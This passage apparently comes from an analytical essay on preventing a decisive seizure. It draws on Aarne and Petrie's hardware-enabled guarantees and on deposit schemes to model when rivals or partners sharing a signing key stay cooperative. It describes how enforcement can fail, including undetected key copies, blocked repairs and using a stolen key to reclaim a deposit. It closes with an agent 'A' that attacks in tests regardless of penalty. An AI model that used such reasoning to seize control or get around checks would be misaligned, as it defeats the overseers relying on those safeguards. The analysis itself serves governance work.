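An assurance can be useful even if A doesn't fully believe it. Suppose fighting now is worth 0.40 to A, and an unrestrained B would leave A with nothing after the upgrade. If A is certain that the upgrade will make B dominant, it will wait only if it thinks B is at least 80 percent likely to show restraint. If A thinks the upgrade has only an even chance of making B dominant, 60 percent is enough. Patell and Guest likewise expect restraint to be much easier to achieve when rivals are unsure about a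 country's future capabilities and intentions.

### Hardware that enforces an agreement

Some of these promises would be easier to believe if hardware enforced them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a proposal to add a second processor to AI chips. This processor could give other countries trustworthy reports on how the owner uses the chip, or refuse to run computations that break agreed rules. A sealed enclosure would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it.

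Aarne and Petrie model an agreement between two rivals in an AI race. Let U be the value of winning the race compared with cooperating, x the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the first to break the agreement wins. The agreement is stable if

U(1 − x)w < 1.

With Aarne and Petrie's example values of U = 1.5 and x = 0.1, w must be below 0.74. For two partners in the signing service, sole control is worth twice a half share, so U is 2. If x is 0.2, the limit on w is then 0.625, the same as the earlier limit on π when d is 0.2. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their result is sensitive to U.

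They expect an agreement based on reports to be more stable than one based on enforced rules. If one country breaks a reporting agreement, the others find out quickly and can respond at once, whereas if it gets around enforced rules, the others are still bound by their hardware. But they say that relying on reports alone would become dangerous if someone could take decisive action before the others responded. They consider this implausible for countries at present, since the action might have to be complete within hours. A lockout in the signing service takes half an hour or less, so the partners need enforced rules as well as reports.

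The partners must still be able to change those rules. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, every major country must sign each new version, and each version expires after a period such as three months. If the countries can't agree on a new version, a majority can extend the old one, so no single country can shut everything down by refusing to sign. But because every country must sign a new version, one that has secretly escaped the rules can block a repair. The partners could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that any two of them may approve a temporary freeze if someone finds a flaw.

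Hardware can't verify everything that matters. A chip might not be able to detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone carries packages or bombs. A module could check who approved a key replacement, but not whether they meant it as maintenance, and it can't detect a copy of the key on a machine outside the system. Countries could claim to have lost chips that they had moved to a secret data centre. Factory inspectors who examine one device in every thousand have only a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, though Aarne and Petrie propose several other checks.

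The signing service has an easier task than a treaty on AI. Its hardware only needs to check signatures and waiting times, and it can hold the key so that nobody has to copy it. If the companies don't trust each other's suppliers, each could provide its own module, and the service could require both to agree. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar arrangement for rival groups of countries. Using two modules would protect each company from hidden flaws in the other's, but either company could then stop the service by disabling its own.

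### When a seizure leaves nobody to punish it

A penalty seems useless against a decisive seizure, because the victim can no longer impose it. Patell and Guest take this problem seriously. Countries normally hold each other to promises because they expect to deal with each other again, but a dominant country might not need to care what the others do. Voters who benefit from a broken promise to a foreign rival may also be unwilling to punish their government for it.

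The objection is much weaker if an outsider holds the penalty and can impose it even after a successful seizure. With two partners and a π of 0.98, a deposit that A forfeits whether or not the seizure succeeds has to be only 0.284 times the service's value, compared with 14.2 times for a penalty only on failed attempts. If the outsider can identify the culprit only half the time, both figures double.

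Such a deposit also reduces fear, because it makes attacking more expensive for everyone. In the Hobbesian trap example, a deposit of 0.12 would raise every partner's cost of attacking above 0.2, which is enough to keep the partners sharing even when their estimates of what sharing is worth differ slightly. But, as with a promise to help only the victim, the outsider must be able to tell who attacked first.

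The outsider must also be beyond the reach of whoever controls the key. If the outsider's computers install updates from the signing service, A could use the stolen key to take back the deposit. The same problem arises if the asset is so important that A could use it to threaten the courts or the government. The partners then can't rely on penalties and have to prevent the seizure itself.

Even a secure deposit restrains A only if A takes its company's losses into account or the company can stop A in time. If A attacks in tests no matter how large the penalty is, a larger deposit will only punish its company afterwards.
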